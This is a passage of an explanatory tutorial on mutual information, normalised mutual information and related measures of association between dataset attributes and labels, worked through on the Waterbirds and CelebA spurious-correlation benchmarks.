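# Measuring how strongly an attribute is correlated with a label: mutual information, normalised mutual information and Cramér's V

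## Attributes, labels and the table of counts

Mutual information, normalised mutual information and Cramér's V each reduce a table of counts to a single number that measures how strongly two categorical variables are associated. Machine-learning researchers apply them to labelled datasets when they suspect that something incidental about the examples, such as the background of a photograph or the hospital that took an X-ray, is correlated with the category a model should learn to predict. A strong association is a reason to worry, because a model can then do well in training by picking up the incidental property. However, each number is calculated only from the counts, which limits how much worry it justifies.

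The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). The *label*, Y, is the category that a model learns to predict, which here is waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or landbird (all other birds). An *attribute*, A, is any other recorded property of an example. Here it is the background, which is land (forest) or water (ocean or lake).

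*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) treats every input as a combination of attributes and *core features*, the properties that the label describes. In Waterbirds, the shape of the bird is a core feature, because a gull shown in a bamboo forest is still labelled a waterbird.

Since Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds, they could also choose how closely background and bird would go together. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, which gives these counts:

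| Waterbirds, training set | Land background | Water background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| Total | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

Statisticians call this a *contingency table*. Each of its four inner cells counts one *group*, all the examples that share a label and an attribute value. The row and column totals, called the *margins*, show how common each label and each background is, but not how labels and backgrounds combine.

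### Reading proportions from the table

A joint proportion is a cell's count divided by the grand total. Landbirds on land make up 3,498 / 4,795, or 73.0%, of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up only 1.2%. A marginal proportion is a row or column total divided by the grand total. In the training set, 23.2% of the pictures show a waterbird and 25.9% have a water background.

A conditional proportion is a cell's count divided by its row or column total, and the two totals can give different results. Of the waterbirds, 1,057 / 1,113 or 95.0% are on water. Of the pictures with water, 1,057 / 1,241 or 85.2% show a waterbird. The difference comes from the margins. Landbirds are more than three times as common as waterbirds, so the 5% of them on water make up 14.8% of the pictures with water.

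The second running example is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Researchers who study this problem usually take blond hair as the label and sex as the attribute. Nobody set the proportions in advance. They are whatever the collection happened to contain:

| CelebA, training set | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 71,629 | 66,874 | 138,503 |
| Blond | 22,880 | 1,387 | 24,267 |
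| Total | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |

Blond women make up 14.1% of all the pictures (a joint proportion), and blond people of either sex make up 14.9% (a marginal one). *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026) describes the association with a single conditional proportion: 94% of the blond people are women. That figure makes the association sound about as strong as the one in Waterbirds, but the proportions down the table's columns give a different impression. Among women 24.2% are blond, and among men 2.0%. Despite this twelvefold difference, knowing the sex does not improve the best guess of hair colour. The best guess is "not blond" for both women and men, and it is right for 85.1% of the pictures whether or not the sex is known. In Waterbirds, knowing the background raises the accuracy of the best guess from 76.8% to 95.0%.

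The two tables also differ in their number of small groups. Waterbirds has two, one for each way in which bird and background can disagree, while CelebA has only one, the blond men. Women who are not blond are the largest group in the CelebA table, with 71,629 pictures, but *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists them as a minority group. This is an easy mistake to make if one expects CelebA to follow the Waterbirds pattern.

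*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists both datasets among four widely used benchmarks for the problem.

### Ordinary training and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model that makes the average error on the training examples as small as possible. In symbols, it minimises

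(1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ its label, f the model, and the loss a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The attribute appears nowhere in this formula. It still makes a difference, because every example has the same weight and so each group counts in proportion to its size. Landbirds on land supply 73.0% of the terms in the Waterbirds average. Waterbirds on land supply 1.2%, and a model could get all 56 of them wrong at very little cost.

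A rule that uses only the background, and labels a picture "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" otherwise, gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures (95.0%) right. It gets every picture wrong in the two groups where bird and background don't match.

Average accuracy hides this failure, so researchers also report *worst-group accuracy*, which *SAGE* (2026) defines as the lowest test accuracy over all combinations of label and attribute. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Real models usually do better, but the ordinarily trained models that Sagawa and colleagues tested on the two datasets were much less accurate on their worst group than on average.

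Sagawa and colleagues gave the Waterbirds test set different group proportions from the training set because measuring accuracy in a rare group requires enough examples of it. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists 2,255 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background in the test set. Waterbirds therefore make up 22.2% of the birds on both water and land, so the background carries no information about the label. When Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy for Waterbirds, they weight the groups by their share of the training set, so the average describes how a model would do on pictures with the training set's proportions. Worst-group accuracy does not depend on the group proportions.

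### What makes a correlation spurious

The bird and the background are associated in the training pictures but not in the test pictures. This is an example of a *spurious correlation*, which from here on means an association between attribute and label that holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model.

Statisticians use the word "spurious" differently, to describe a correlation that is not causal, because it arose by chance or because some third thing drives both variables. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 machine-learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. Far more papers objected that a correlation fails to generalise to new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm when relied on (80) or is one a human would not rely on (53). Many papers raised more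 than one of these objections. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "rarely a property of the data itself" and mostly reflects what the developer or user wants from the model.

A correlation can be spurious in the causal sense but not in the generalisation sense. In Bell and Wang's example, tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated because the phase of the moon drives both. The correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it will still hold next year, so moonlight can be used to predict the tide. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, counts a non-causal feature that often occurs with a class as spurious only if the classifier treats it as a feature of that class, so identifying a spurious feature requires examining a trained model as well as the data.

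Even under the generalisation sense, deciding whether a correlation is spurious takes judgement, as CelebA shows. Yang and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one that holds in training but not in test data, and they list CelebA as an example. But the association is almost as strong in CelebA's own test set, where 2,480 of the 2,660 blond people (93.2%) are women, against 94.3% in training. The listing makes sense only if the test data come from some other population, with the four groups in different proportions. Yang and colleagues do set up their problem this way, since they want a model that performs well under the least favourable mixture of groups. We can't determine from the 162,770 training pictures whether anyone will ever run a hair-colour classifier on such a population.

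### Two datasets with the same table

No statistic can flag the spurious cases, and an invented example shows why.

Suppose a plant nursery photographs 4,795 tomato plants and labels each one upright or wilted. In the first version of the dataset the attribute is the soil in the pot, moist or dry. In the second version it is the bench under the pot, wooden or steel. The photographer did most of the upright plants on one day at the wooden bench and most of the wilted ones on another day at the steel bench. Suppose also that the counts come out the same:

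| | Moist soil, or wooden bench | Dry soil, or steel bench |
|---|---|---|
| Upright | 3,498 | 184 |
| Wilted | 56 | 1,057 |

The correlation between steel benches and wilting is spurious, because it is an accident of who photographed which tomato plants on which day. At another nursery, the benches may all be plastic. The correlation between dry soil and wilting appears not to be spurious, because dry soil makes tomato plants wilt and will still do so at another nursery.

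Any function of the counts receives the same four numbers in both cases, so it must return the same value. Reading that value as "spurious" would be wrong for the soil, and reading it as "not spurious" would be wrong for the bench. This applies to the three measures here and to any other measure computed from the counts. More data of the same kind would not help, because with ten times as many plants, both tables could grow tenfold.

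The soil correlation may not be so safe. In a nursery where a fungus causes most of the wilting, dry soil would probably predict wilting much less well, and a grower who wants a model to judge the leaves may not want it to use the soil at all. This makes the counts an even weaker guide to which correlations are safe, since even a known causal link does not guarantee that an association will be as strong elsewhere.

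The same problem occurs outside small tables. In *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023) simulated four datasets of 100 points, each with an exposure, an outcome and a third measured factor. In all four, a straight line through exposure and outcome has a slope of 1, the exposure has a correlation of 0.7 with the third factor, and the scatter plots give no clear clue to the mechanism. But the true effect of the exposure differs between datasets. In one it is only 0.5, because the third factor affects both exposure and outcome, and in another the whole effect passes through the third factor. They advise asking people who know the subject how the variables influence one another and, failing that, finding out which came first.

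For a labelled dataset, that means finding out how somebody put it together. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) traces many spurious correlations to this stage, when some groups end up over-represented or a small sample shows a pattern that the wider population lacks. Bell and Wang recount a well-known medical counterpart to the steel bench, a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues of pneumonia detection in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position indicated the hospital, which was a good predictor of how common pneumonia was. A table of hospital against diagnosis would have shown that association, but not the token.

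### The input to all three measures, and entropy

Mutual information, normalised mutual information and Cramér's V use only the contingency table as input. Yao and colleagues, for instance, compute Cramér's V for nine datasets from the number of examples with each combination of label and attribute value, without using the images or any model.

What the measures can do is grade the strength of an association, and two of them do it by way of *entropy*, the average uncertainty about a variable. An outcome with probability p carries a surprise of −log p, which is zero for a certainty and grows as the outcome gets rarer. Entropy is the average surprise:

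H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

For the Waterbirds label, a landbird has probability 0.768 and a surprise of 0.264, and a waterbird has probability 0.232 and a surprise of 1.461. The entropy is 0.768 × 0.264 + 0.232 × 1.461 = 0.542.

That figure is in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give *bits*. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the same entropy is 0.782 bits. With two labels, entropy is highest when the split is even, at 0.693 nats (exactly 1 bit), and zero when every example has the same label. The CelebA label is split less evenly than the Waterbirds label, so its entropy is lower, at 0.421 nats (0.608 bits).

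These entropies depend only on the row totals, so they would be the same if the backgrounds were unrelated to the birds. Mutual information measures the association between background and bird as the average amount by which knowing the background reduces uncertainty about the bird.

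## Mutual information

The usual definition of mutual information (MI) compares the table with what it would look like if attribute and label were unrelated. Each group's share of the data would then be the product of two marginal proportions. In the Waterbirds training set, 23.2% of the pictures show a waterbird and 25.9% have a water background, so waterbirds on water would make up 0.232 × 0.259, or 6.0%. They actually make up 22.0%, which is 3.67 times as much. MI is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over all groups, with each group weighted by its actual share:

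I(A;Y) = Σ p(a,y) log [ p(a,y) / (p(a) p(y)) ]

Groups that are more common than they would be without an association contribute positive amounts, and rarer ones contribute negative amounts. An empty cell contributes nothing. With natural logarithms, the two running examples work out as follows:

| Group | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Log of ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.7295 | 0.5691 | 0.248 | 0.1811 |
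| Landbird on water | 0.0384 | 0.1987 | −1.645 | −0.0631 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.0117 | 0.1720 | −2.690 | −0.0314 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.2204 | 0.0601 | 1.300 | 0.2866 |
| **Waterbirds, total** | | | | **0.373** |
| Woman, not blond | 0.4401 | 0.4941 | −0.116 | −0.0509 |
| Man, not blond | 0.4108 | 0.3568 | 0.141 | 0.0579 |
| Woman, blond | 0.1406 | 0.0866 | 0.485 | 0.0681 |
| Man, blond | 0.0085 | 0.0625 | −1.993 | −0.0170 |
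| **CelebA, total** | | | | **0.058** |

The mutual information is 0.538 bits for Waterbirds and 0.084 bits for CelebA. It is more than six times as high for Waterbirds, even though 95% of waterbirds are on water and a similar proportion of blond people, 94%, are women.

### Mutual information as a reduction in uncertainty

The formula does not look like a reduction in uncertainty, but it takes only one step to turn it into one. A joint probability p(a,y) equals p(a) times p(y|a), the probability of the label given the attribute. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore p(y|a) / p(y), and the sum splits in two:

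I(A;Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(a,y) log p(y|a) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y|A) is the *conditional entropy*, the average uncertainty about the label that remains once the attribute is known. In Waterbirds, 1.6% of the birds on land backgrounds are waterbirds, which gives an entropy of 0.081 nats. On water backgrounds, 85.2% are waterbirds, which gives 0.420 nats. Weighting these entropies by how common each background is gives an average of 0.169 nats. The entropy of the label is 0.542 nats, so knowing the background removes 0.373 nats of uncertainty.

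The same calculation for CelebA gives 0.421 − 0.363 = 0.058. The entropy of hair colour is 0.099 among men and 0.553 among women, which is higher than the 0.421 for everyone together. Learning that the person in a picture is a woman makes the hair colour harder to predict, because women's hair is closer to an even split. This can happen for one sex even though the average entropy over both sexes never increases.

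Splitting the logarithm into three parts gives another form:

I(A;Y) = H(A) + H(Y) − H(A,Y)

Here H(A,Y) is the entropy of the group as a single variable with four values. The mutual information is 0.5718 + 0.5418 − 0.7405 = 0.3731 for Waterbirds and 0.6801 + 0.4211 − 1.0431 = 0.0581 for CelebA. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) gave both forms for the rate at which information gets through a noisy channel, and interpreted the second as the amount that the sent and received signals have in common.

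### Lower and upper limits

MI is symmetric because swapping A and Y leaves the formula unchanged. Knowing the bird reduces uncertainty about the background by the same 0.373 nats. MI therefore does not indicate which variable influences the other.

MI is never negative, and it is zero only if attribute and label are independent. The proof uses the fact that ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Summing over the cells that are not empty,

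−I(A;Y) = Σ p(a,y) ln [ p(a) p(y) / p(a,y) ] ≤ Σ p(a,y) [ p(a) p(y) / p(a,y) − 1 ] = Σ p(a) p(y) − 1 ≤ 0

The first inequality is an equality only if each of these cells has exactly the share that independence would give it. The second is an equality only if independence would also leave the empty cells empty. The Waterbirds test set meets both conditions, so its MI is exactly zero. A value of exactly zero would be unusual in a random sample, because chance alone produces a small positive value.

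*Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) defines MI as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, the divergence is between the actual joint distribution of the attribute and the label and the distribution with the same margins but no association.

MI also cannot exceed the smaller of H(Y) and H(A). Conditional entropy is an average of surprises, which are never negative, so H(Y) − H(Y|A) is at most H(Y). MI is symmetric, so it is at most H(A) too. This upper limit is 0.542 nats for Waterbirds and 0.421 nats for CelebA.

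MI reaches H(Y) when the attribute fully determines the label. If Sagawa and colleagues had put every bird on its matching background, the MI would have been 0.542. The 240 mismatched pictures are 5% of the training set, but they lower the MI by nearly a third. Because the maximum depends on the marginal distributions, a given MI can be close to it in one dataset and far from it in another. Researchers often divide MI by entropies to correct for this.

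### A mismatch of units in *Change is Hard*

*Change is Hard*, by Yang and colleagues, lists MI in nats and entropies in bits for a range of datasets, so combining the two without converting them gives wrong answers. Its MI is 0.37 for Waterbirds and 0.06 for CelebA, which matches the values above in nats (0.373 and 0.058) and not those in bits (0.538 and 0.084). Its entropies match the values in bits: 0.78 for the label and 0.82 for the background in Waterbirds, and 0.61 for hair colour and 0.98 for sex in CelebA.

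One can spot the problem without redoing the calculation. A variable with two values has an entropy of at most 0.693 nats, so 0.78, 0.82 and 0.98 can't be in nats. The same tables give a label entropy of 1.58 for MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, for which the maximum is 1.10 nats.

In Yang and colleagues' figures for Waterbirds, the MI of 0.37 is in nats but the label entropy of 0.78 is in bits. Subtracting one from the other therefore doesn't give the uncertainty about the label that remains once the background is known. The result is 0.41, in no valid unit, while the correct figure is 0.243 bits, or 0.169 nats. Similarly, putting the published MI and entropies into their formula for normalised mutual information gives 0.46, while they report 0.67. The 0.67 is right, so the mismatch seems to affect only the separate MI and entropy columns. Multiplying the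 MI values by 1.44 converts them to bits.

### What the number means for prediction

The *log loss* is a penalty for a forecast that gives a probability for each label instead of a single guess. It equals −log q, where q is the probability the forecast gave to the correct label. In nats, the loss is 0.105 when q = 0.9 and 2.303 when q = 0.1.

In Waterbirds, a forecaster who knows only how common each label is does best by giving every picture a 23.2% chance of showing a waterbird. The average log loss is then 0.542, the entropy of the label. A forecaster who also knows the background does best by giving a 1.6% chance on land and an 85.2% chance on water. This lowers the average log loss to 0.169, the conditional entropy of the label given the background. MI is how much knowing the attribute lowers the best achievable average log loss.

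Log loss, usually called cross-entropy in this setting, is also the most common loss for training classifiers. So a model could lower its average training loss by 0.373 nats by using the background alone, compared with using no information about the picture. A real model also sees the bird, and the background may add much less once the model has that information. Conditional mutual information measures this extra benefit.

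Other penalties would give other measures of the same kind. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, asked which of these measures satisfy a basic requirement. The requirement is roughly that merging label values that the attribute does not help to tell apart should not increase the measured benefit of knowing the attribute.

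Accuracy fails this test once there are three labels. A dataset might have 40% landbirds, all on land, and 30% gulls and 30% mallards, all on water. Without the background, the best guess is "landbird", which is right 40% of the time. Knowing the background raises accuracy to 70%, a gain of 30 percentage points, since on water one still has to choose between gull and mallard. If gulls and mallards are merged into "waterbird", knowing the background raises accuracy from 60% to 100%, a gain of 40 points, although the background is no more informative than before. MI is 0.673 nats in both cases.

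Jiao and colleagues proved that when the label has three or more values, MI is the only measure of this kind that meets the requirement, up to a constant factor. When the label has two values, a family of measures meets it, including the gain in accuracy. The label has two values in both Waterbirds and CelebA, so the theorem is no reason to prefer MI to the accuracy gain for either dataset.

### Why accuracy can stay the same

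The choice between accuracy and log loss matters for CelebA. Knowing a person's sex doesn't make guesses of their hair colour more accurate, because the best guess is "not blond" for both women and men. But it does improve the predicted probabilities. Predicting a 24.2% chance of blond hair for women and 2.0% for men, instead of 14.9% for everyone, lowers the log loss from 0.421 to 0.363. In Waterbirds, knowing the background improves both accuracy and log loss.

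A measure called *lambda* captures the accuracy gain. It comes from the statisticians Leo Goodman and William Kruskal. Goodman and Kruskal (1954), in *Measures of Association for Cross Classifications*, were looking for alternatives to measures based on the chi-squared statistic, and wanted ones that correspond to something a person might do with the table. A memoir of Goodman from the National Academy of Sciences (2024) describes their approach as an analogue of R², the share of prediction error that a regression removes. Lambda is the share of wrong guesses that knowing the attribute removes:

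λ = (errors without A − errors with A) / errors without A

For Waterbirds, always guessing "landbird" gives 1,113 errors and guessing from the background gives 240, so lambda is 0.784. For CelebA, both methods give 24,267 errors, so lambda is zero.

Unlike MI, lambda depends on which variable is being guessed. Guessing the background from the bird gives 0.807, while the reverse gives 0.784. In CelebA, lambda is zero in both directions, even though women are about twelve times as likely as men to be blond. Guessing sex from hair colour gives zero because women are the majority among both blond and non-blond people, so the best guess is always "woman".

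That makes lambda a poor test of whether an association exists. It is still the right measure for someone who has to make one guess per picture and cares equally about every mistake. But training can lower a model's log loss by shifting its probabilities long before any of its guesses change.

Accuracy can also make a signal look more informative than it is. In Shannon's example, a channel sends 1,000 symbols a second, each a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and gets 1% of them wrong. The receiver doesn't know which symbols are wrong, and Shannon calculated that this uncertainty subtracts 81 bits a second, leaving 919. Counting the correct symbols would give 990. If the received symbols were unrelated to the sent ones, half would still be right by chance, so the same count would give 500 bits a second even though the channel transmits no information.

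### Pointwise mutual information

MI is an average, and an average can hide a small group with a very strong association. The logarithm for a single cell, before weighting by the cell's share, is its *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

PMI(a,y) = log [ p(a,y) / (p(a) p(y)) ]

The "log of ratio" column above lists each cell's PMI. A cell's contribution to MI is its PMI times its share of the data.

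In CelebA the PMI of blond men is −1.993. The training set has 1,387 of them, but would have about 10,177 without an association. Relative to independence, they are scarcer than landbirds on water are in Waterbirds (−1.645), although CelebA's MI is less than a sixth as high. MI is the average PMI over all pictures, and blond men barely affect it because they make up only 0.9% of the pictures. Yet an ordinarily trained model can do badly on such a small group with little effect on its average loss. Women who are not blond are also fewer than they would be without the association, but their PMI is only −0.116.

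The use of PMI to measure association between words goes back to Church and Hanks in 1990. They looked at distinct pairs of words rather than averaging over all pairs, as described in *Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021). *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) gives "drink" and "coffee" as an example of a verb and object with high PMI.

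PMI can also be calculated between a word and a label, which helps to find suspicious attributes. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) did this for SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. Crowd workers had read the first sentence of each pair and written a second that was definitely true given the first, might be true, or contradicted it. The paper calculated the PMI between each of these three labels and every word in the sentences the workers wrote. Words such as "nobody" and "no" were associated with contradiction, "outdoors" and "animal" with sentences that were definitely true, and "tall" and "sad" with sentences that might be true.

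Most of these words are rare. The five with the highest PMI for contradiction each appear in between 0.1% and 3.2% of the contradicting sentences. Rarity keeps a word's MI with the label low, even when its PMI is high. Suppose the three labels are equally common and a word appears in 3% of the contradictions and nowhere else. The label is certain whenever the word appears, so its PMI with contradiction is 1.10 nats, the highest possible for a label with a probability of one third. But the word is absent from 99% of all sentences, and its absence barely changes the label probabilities, so the MI between its presence and the label is only 0.011 nats. Someone who ranked attributes by MI would probably skip it.

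Many such words together can matter a great deal, even if each has a low MI with the label. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the written sentences, without the sentences they were supposed to follow from or contradict. It got 67.0% of the SNLI labels right, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common label.

PMI's sensitivity to rare cases is also a drawback, because a word that occurs three times, always with the same label, gets the same PMI as one that does so three thousand times. Gururangan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 100 to the raw counts, which pulls the values for rare words towards zero.

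Aka and colleagues used PMI to look for gender bias in the labels that an image classifier assigns. They took the PMI of a label such as "bike" with "woman" and subtracted its PMI with "man". The label's overall frequency cancels out, leaving the logarithm of the ratio of the label's rate among women to its rate among men. For blond hair in CelebA, the difference is 0.485 − (−1.993) = 2.478, the logarithm of 11.9. When they ranked thousands of labels by such differences, the rankings depended heavily on the measure used, partly because some measures rank common labels higher and others rank rare ones higher. Only seven labels were in the top 100 for both one variant of PMI and the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap. Aka and colleagues found a normalised form of PMI the most useful in practice, because it let them compare rare and common labels.

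## Normalised mutual information

A raw MI value is hard to interpret on its own because the upper limit of MI, the smaller of the two entropies, differs between datasets. In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) note that whether a mutual information of 10 is large depends on the context.

Yang and colleagues report an MI of 0.03 nats for both MultiNLI, where the attribute is whether the text contains a negation, and CXRMultisite, a collection of chest X-rays where the label is pneumonia and the attribute is the hospital. Fewer than 2% of the X-rays show pneumonia, so the label entropy, which is the upper limit on MI here, is only about 0.08 nats, and 0.03 is around a third of that. In MultiNLI the limit is about 0.26 nats, and 0.03 is roughly an eighth of it.

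A dataset can also have a higher MI than another but a weaker association. NICO++, a photograph collection with 60 classes, has an MI of 0.11 nats, nearly twice CelebA's 0.06. But with so many classes there is far more uncertainty about the label, so the 0.11 nats are a smaller share of it.

*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) is MI divided by an entropy or a combination of entropies, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. The units cancel if MI and the entropies are in the same unit. Yang and colleagues' version of NMI is 0.13 for CXRMultisite and 0.04 for MultiNLI, and it is higher for CelebA (0.11) than for NICO++ (0.04).

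### Several measures with one name

The derivation in *Normalized Symmetric Mutual Information* starts from this upper limit, which is at most the average of the two entropies. Dividing by the average therefore can't give more than 1. The same reasoning allows several other divisors:

I(A;Y) ≤ min(H(A), H(Y)) ≤ √(H(A) H(Y)) ≤ ½(H(A) + H(Y)) ≤ max(H(A), H(Y)) ≤ H(A,Y)

The last step holds because two variables together are at least as uncertain as either one alone. Researchers have used all five divisors, often under the same name. Theil's U is a closely related measure that divides the mutual information by the entropy of one chosen variable.

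| Version | Formula | Waterbirds | CelebA | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller entropy | I / min(H(A), H(Y)) | 0.689 | 0.138 | the variable with the higher entropy determines the other |
| Geometric mean | I / √(H(A) H(Y)) | 0.670 | 0.109 | each variable determines the other |
| Arithmetic mean | 2I / (H(A) + H(Y)) | 0.670 | 0.106 | each variable determines the other |
| Larger entropy | I / max(H(A), H(Y)) | 0.653 | 0.085 | each variable determines the other |
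| Joint entropy | I / H(A,Y) | 0.504 | 0.056 | each variable determines the other |
| Theil's U, label given attribute | I / H(Y) | 0.689 | 0.138 | the attribute determines the label |
| Theil's U, attribute given label | I / H(A) | 0.653 | 0.085 | the label determines the attribute |

The first four versions nearly agree on Waterbirds because bird and background have similar entropies. They differ much more on CXRMultisite, where the hospital has about four times the entropy of the label. Dividing by the smaller entropy gives a score of roughly 0.34 there, while dividing by the larger gives 0.08.

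The same line of code can use a different divisor depending on the version of scikit-learn, a Python library. According to its documentation, `sklearn.metrics.normalized_mutual_info_score` offers the first four divisors, and the default changed from the geometric to the arithmetic mean in version 0.22. For CXRMultisite, that would change the score from about 0.17 to 0.13.

Yang and colleagues divide by the arithmetic mean. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, divide by the joint entropy. They were looking for associations between demographic attributes and labels in datasets of facial expressions, such as too many women among the happy faces. Both papers call the result normalised mutual information, but their scores are not comparable. Waterbirds would score 0.67 with the first formula and 0.50 with the second.

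The gap comes from how each divisor treats the uncertainty that remains in each variable once the other is known:

H(A,Y) = I(A;Y) + H(A|Y) + H(Y|A)

½(H(A) + H(Y)) = I(A;Y) + ½(H(A|Y) + H(Y|A))

The joint entropy includes all of the remaining uncertainty, and the arithmetic mean includes half of it. If normalising by the arithmetic mean gives N, normalising by the joint entropy therefore gives N / (2 − N). The two versions always rank datasets in the same order, and when the association is weak, the joint version is about half the arithmetic one.

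Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also give a normalised form of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which divides a cell's PMI by −log p(a,y). It runs from −1, for a combination that never occurs, to 1, for two values that occur only together. Aka and colleagues found this kind of measure most useful for comparing rare and common labels. Normalising can change how cells rank. Blond men in CelebA have a lower PMI than landbirds on water in Waterbirds (−1.993 against −1.645), but their normalised PMI is closer to zero (−0.42 against −0.50).

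### What scores of 0, 1 and one half mean

Every version is 0 exactly when attribute and label are independent, though some are undefined if either has only one value, because its entropy is then zero. The versions differ more at the top of the scale. In an example from Jerdee and colleagues, one person sorts 27 objects into nine groups of three, and another sorts them into three groups of nine, each made up of three of the small groups. Suppose the small groups are hospitals and the large ones are diagnoses. The hospital then determines the diagnosis, so a model could get every training example right from the hospital alone. Dividing by the smaller entropy gives 1, as does Theil's U for the diagnosis given the hospital. But the arithmetic version gives only 0.67 and the joint version 0.50, because each diagnosis leaves three possible hospitals.

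So if an attribute has more values than the label, it can be a perfect shortcut and still score well below 1 on most versions. This can't happen in Waterbirds or CelebA, because both variables have two values, and if one determines the other, the reverse is also true.

An NMI of 0.1 or 0.2 can come from an association that most people would call substantial, and a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that an association is halfway to perfect. For example, a dataset might have two equally common labels and two equally common backgrounds, with the background matched to the label in half of the pictures and chosen by coin toss in the rest. Background and label then agree in 75% of the pictures, but NMI is only 0.19 (0.10 with the joint entropy). *On Normalized Mutual Information* (Kvålseth, 2017) discusses this kind of problem as one of "value validity" and tabulates the same 0.19, along with 0.71 when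 the matched share is nine tenths.

### Theil's U

The *uncertainty coefficient*, or Theil's U, is the share of the uncertainty about one variable that the other removes. Signorell, in *Uncertainty Coefficient*, which documents a function for the statistical language R, gives the standard formula with a reference to a 1972 book by Henri Theil. For the label given the attribute it is

U(Y|A) = [H(A) + H(Y) − H(A,Y)] / H(Y) = I(A;Y) / H(Y)

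In CelebA, knowing a person's sex removes 13.8% of the uncertainty about their hair colour, while knowing their hair colour removes only 8.5% of the uncertainty about their sex. The reduction is 0.058 nats in both cases, but there is more uncertainty about sex to begin with. The arithmetic version of NMI averages these two percentages, weighting each by the entropy of the variable being predicted. Signorell's function returns a symmetric version unless the user specifies a direction.

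For a labelled dataset, U(Y|A) is probably the easiest version to interpret, because a model predicts the label rather than the attribute. It is the share of log loss that a forecaster could eliminate by being told the attribute. In Waterbirds, this share is 69%.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues correctly describe U as the proportion by which uncertainty about one variable falls, but their printed formula divides the reduction by the entropy of the other variable, which gives U in the wrong direction. The result still lies between 0 and 1, so the error is easy to miss. For hair colour given sex, the printed formula gives 0.085 instead of 0.138.

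### Unequal margins

Normalising puts every score on a scale from 0 to 1, but a given dataset may be unable to reach the top of it. Suppose CelebA had no blond men at all, and the numbers of women, men and blond people stayed the same:

| CelebA, no blond men | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond | 70,242 | 68,261 | 138,503 |
| Blond | 24,267 | 0 | 24,267 |
| Total | 94,509 | 68,261 | 162,770 |

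The association between blond hair and being a woman is now as strong as these margins allow. Yet MI rises only from 0.058 to 0.090 nats, and NMI with the arithmetic mean from 0.106 to 0.164. Theil's U for hair colour given sex rises to 0.215. Most women are still not blond, so knowing that someone is a woman leaves her hair colour uncertain.

With fixed margins, one cell of a two-by-two table determines the other three, and MI is highest at one end of that cell's range. The other end for CelebA would be a dataset in which every blond person is a man. Its arithmetic score would be 0.27, the highest possible with CelebA's margins, because there are fewer men than women and blond people would therefore make up a larger share of the men than they could of the women. For Waterbirds the highest possible score is 0.82, because 128 more pictures have water backgrounds than show waterbirds.

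A researcher who flagged only scores above 0.5 would therefore never flag a dataset with CelebA's margins, even one with an empty group. A model trained on the data in the table above, for example, would have no examples of blond men.

The margins also affect NMI when the conditional proportions stay the same. Yang and colleagues built CXRMultisite so that 90% of the X-rays with pneumonia come from a hospital in Boston and 90% of the healthy ones come from Stanford. Its arithmetic NMI is 0.13. If half of the X-rays showed pneumonia and both 90% figures stayed the same, the score would be 0.53. The difference remains after dividing by the entropies because MI and the entropies don't shrink in proportion as one label becomes rarer.

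The lower scores are correct, because knowing the hospital removes less of the total uncertainty when pneumonia is rare. But a researcher who wants to know how unevenly the hospitals are represented within each label would do better to look at the conditional proportions.

### The criticism by Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman

Jerdee and colleagues call NMI a biased measure. Their argument is about scoring algorithms that divide a network into communities, where NMI compares the algorithm's grouping with a known correct one. It also applies to labelled datasets if we treat the label as the correct grouping and the attribute as the algorithm's.

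One objection from Jerdee and colleagues is that MI favours groupings with too many groups. An algorithm that puts every object into its own group has found nothing, but its MI with the correct grouping is as high as possible. They explain this by treating MI as the amount of information saved when sending the correct grouping to somebody who already has the algorithm's grouping. The usual formula leaves out the information needed to send the contingency table as well, and when every object is its own group, that table reveals the whole correct grouping.

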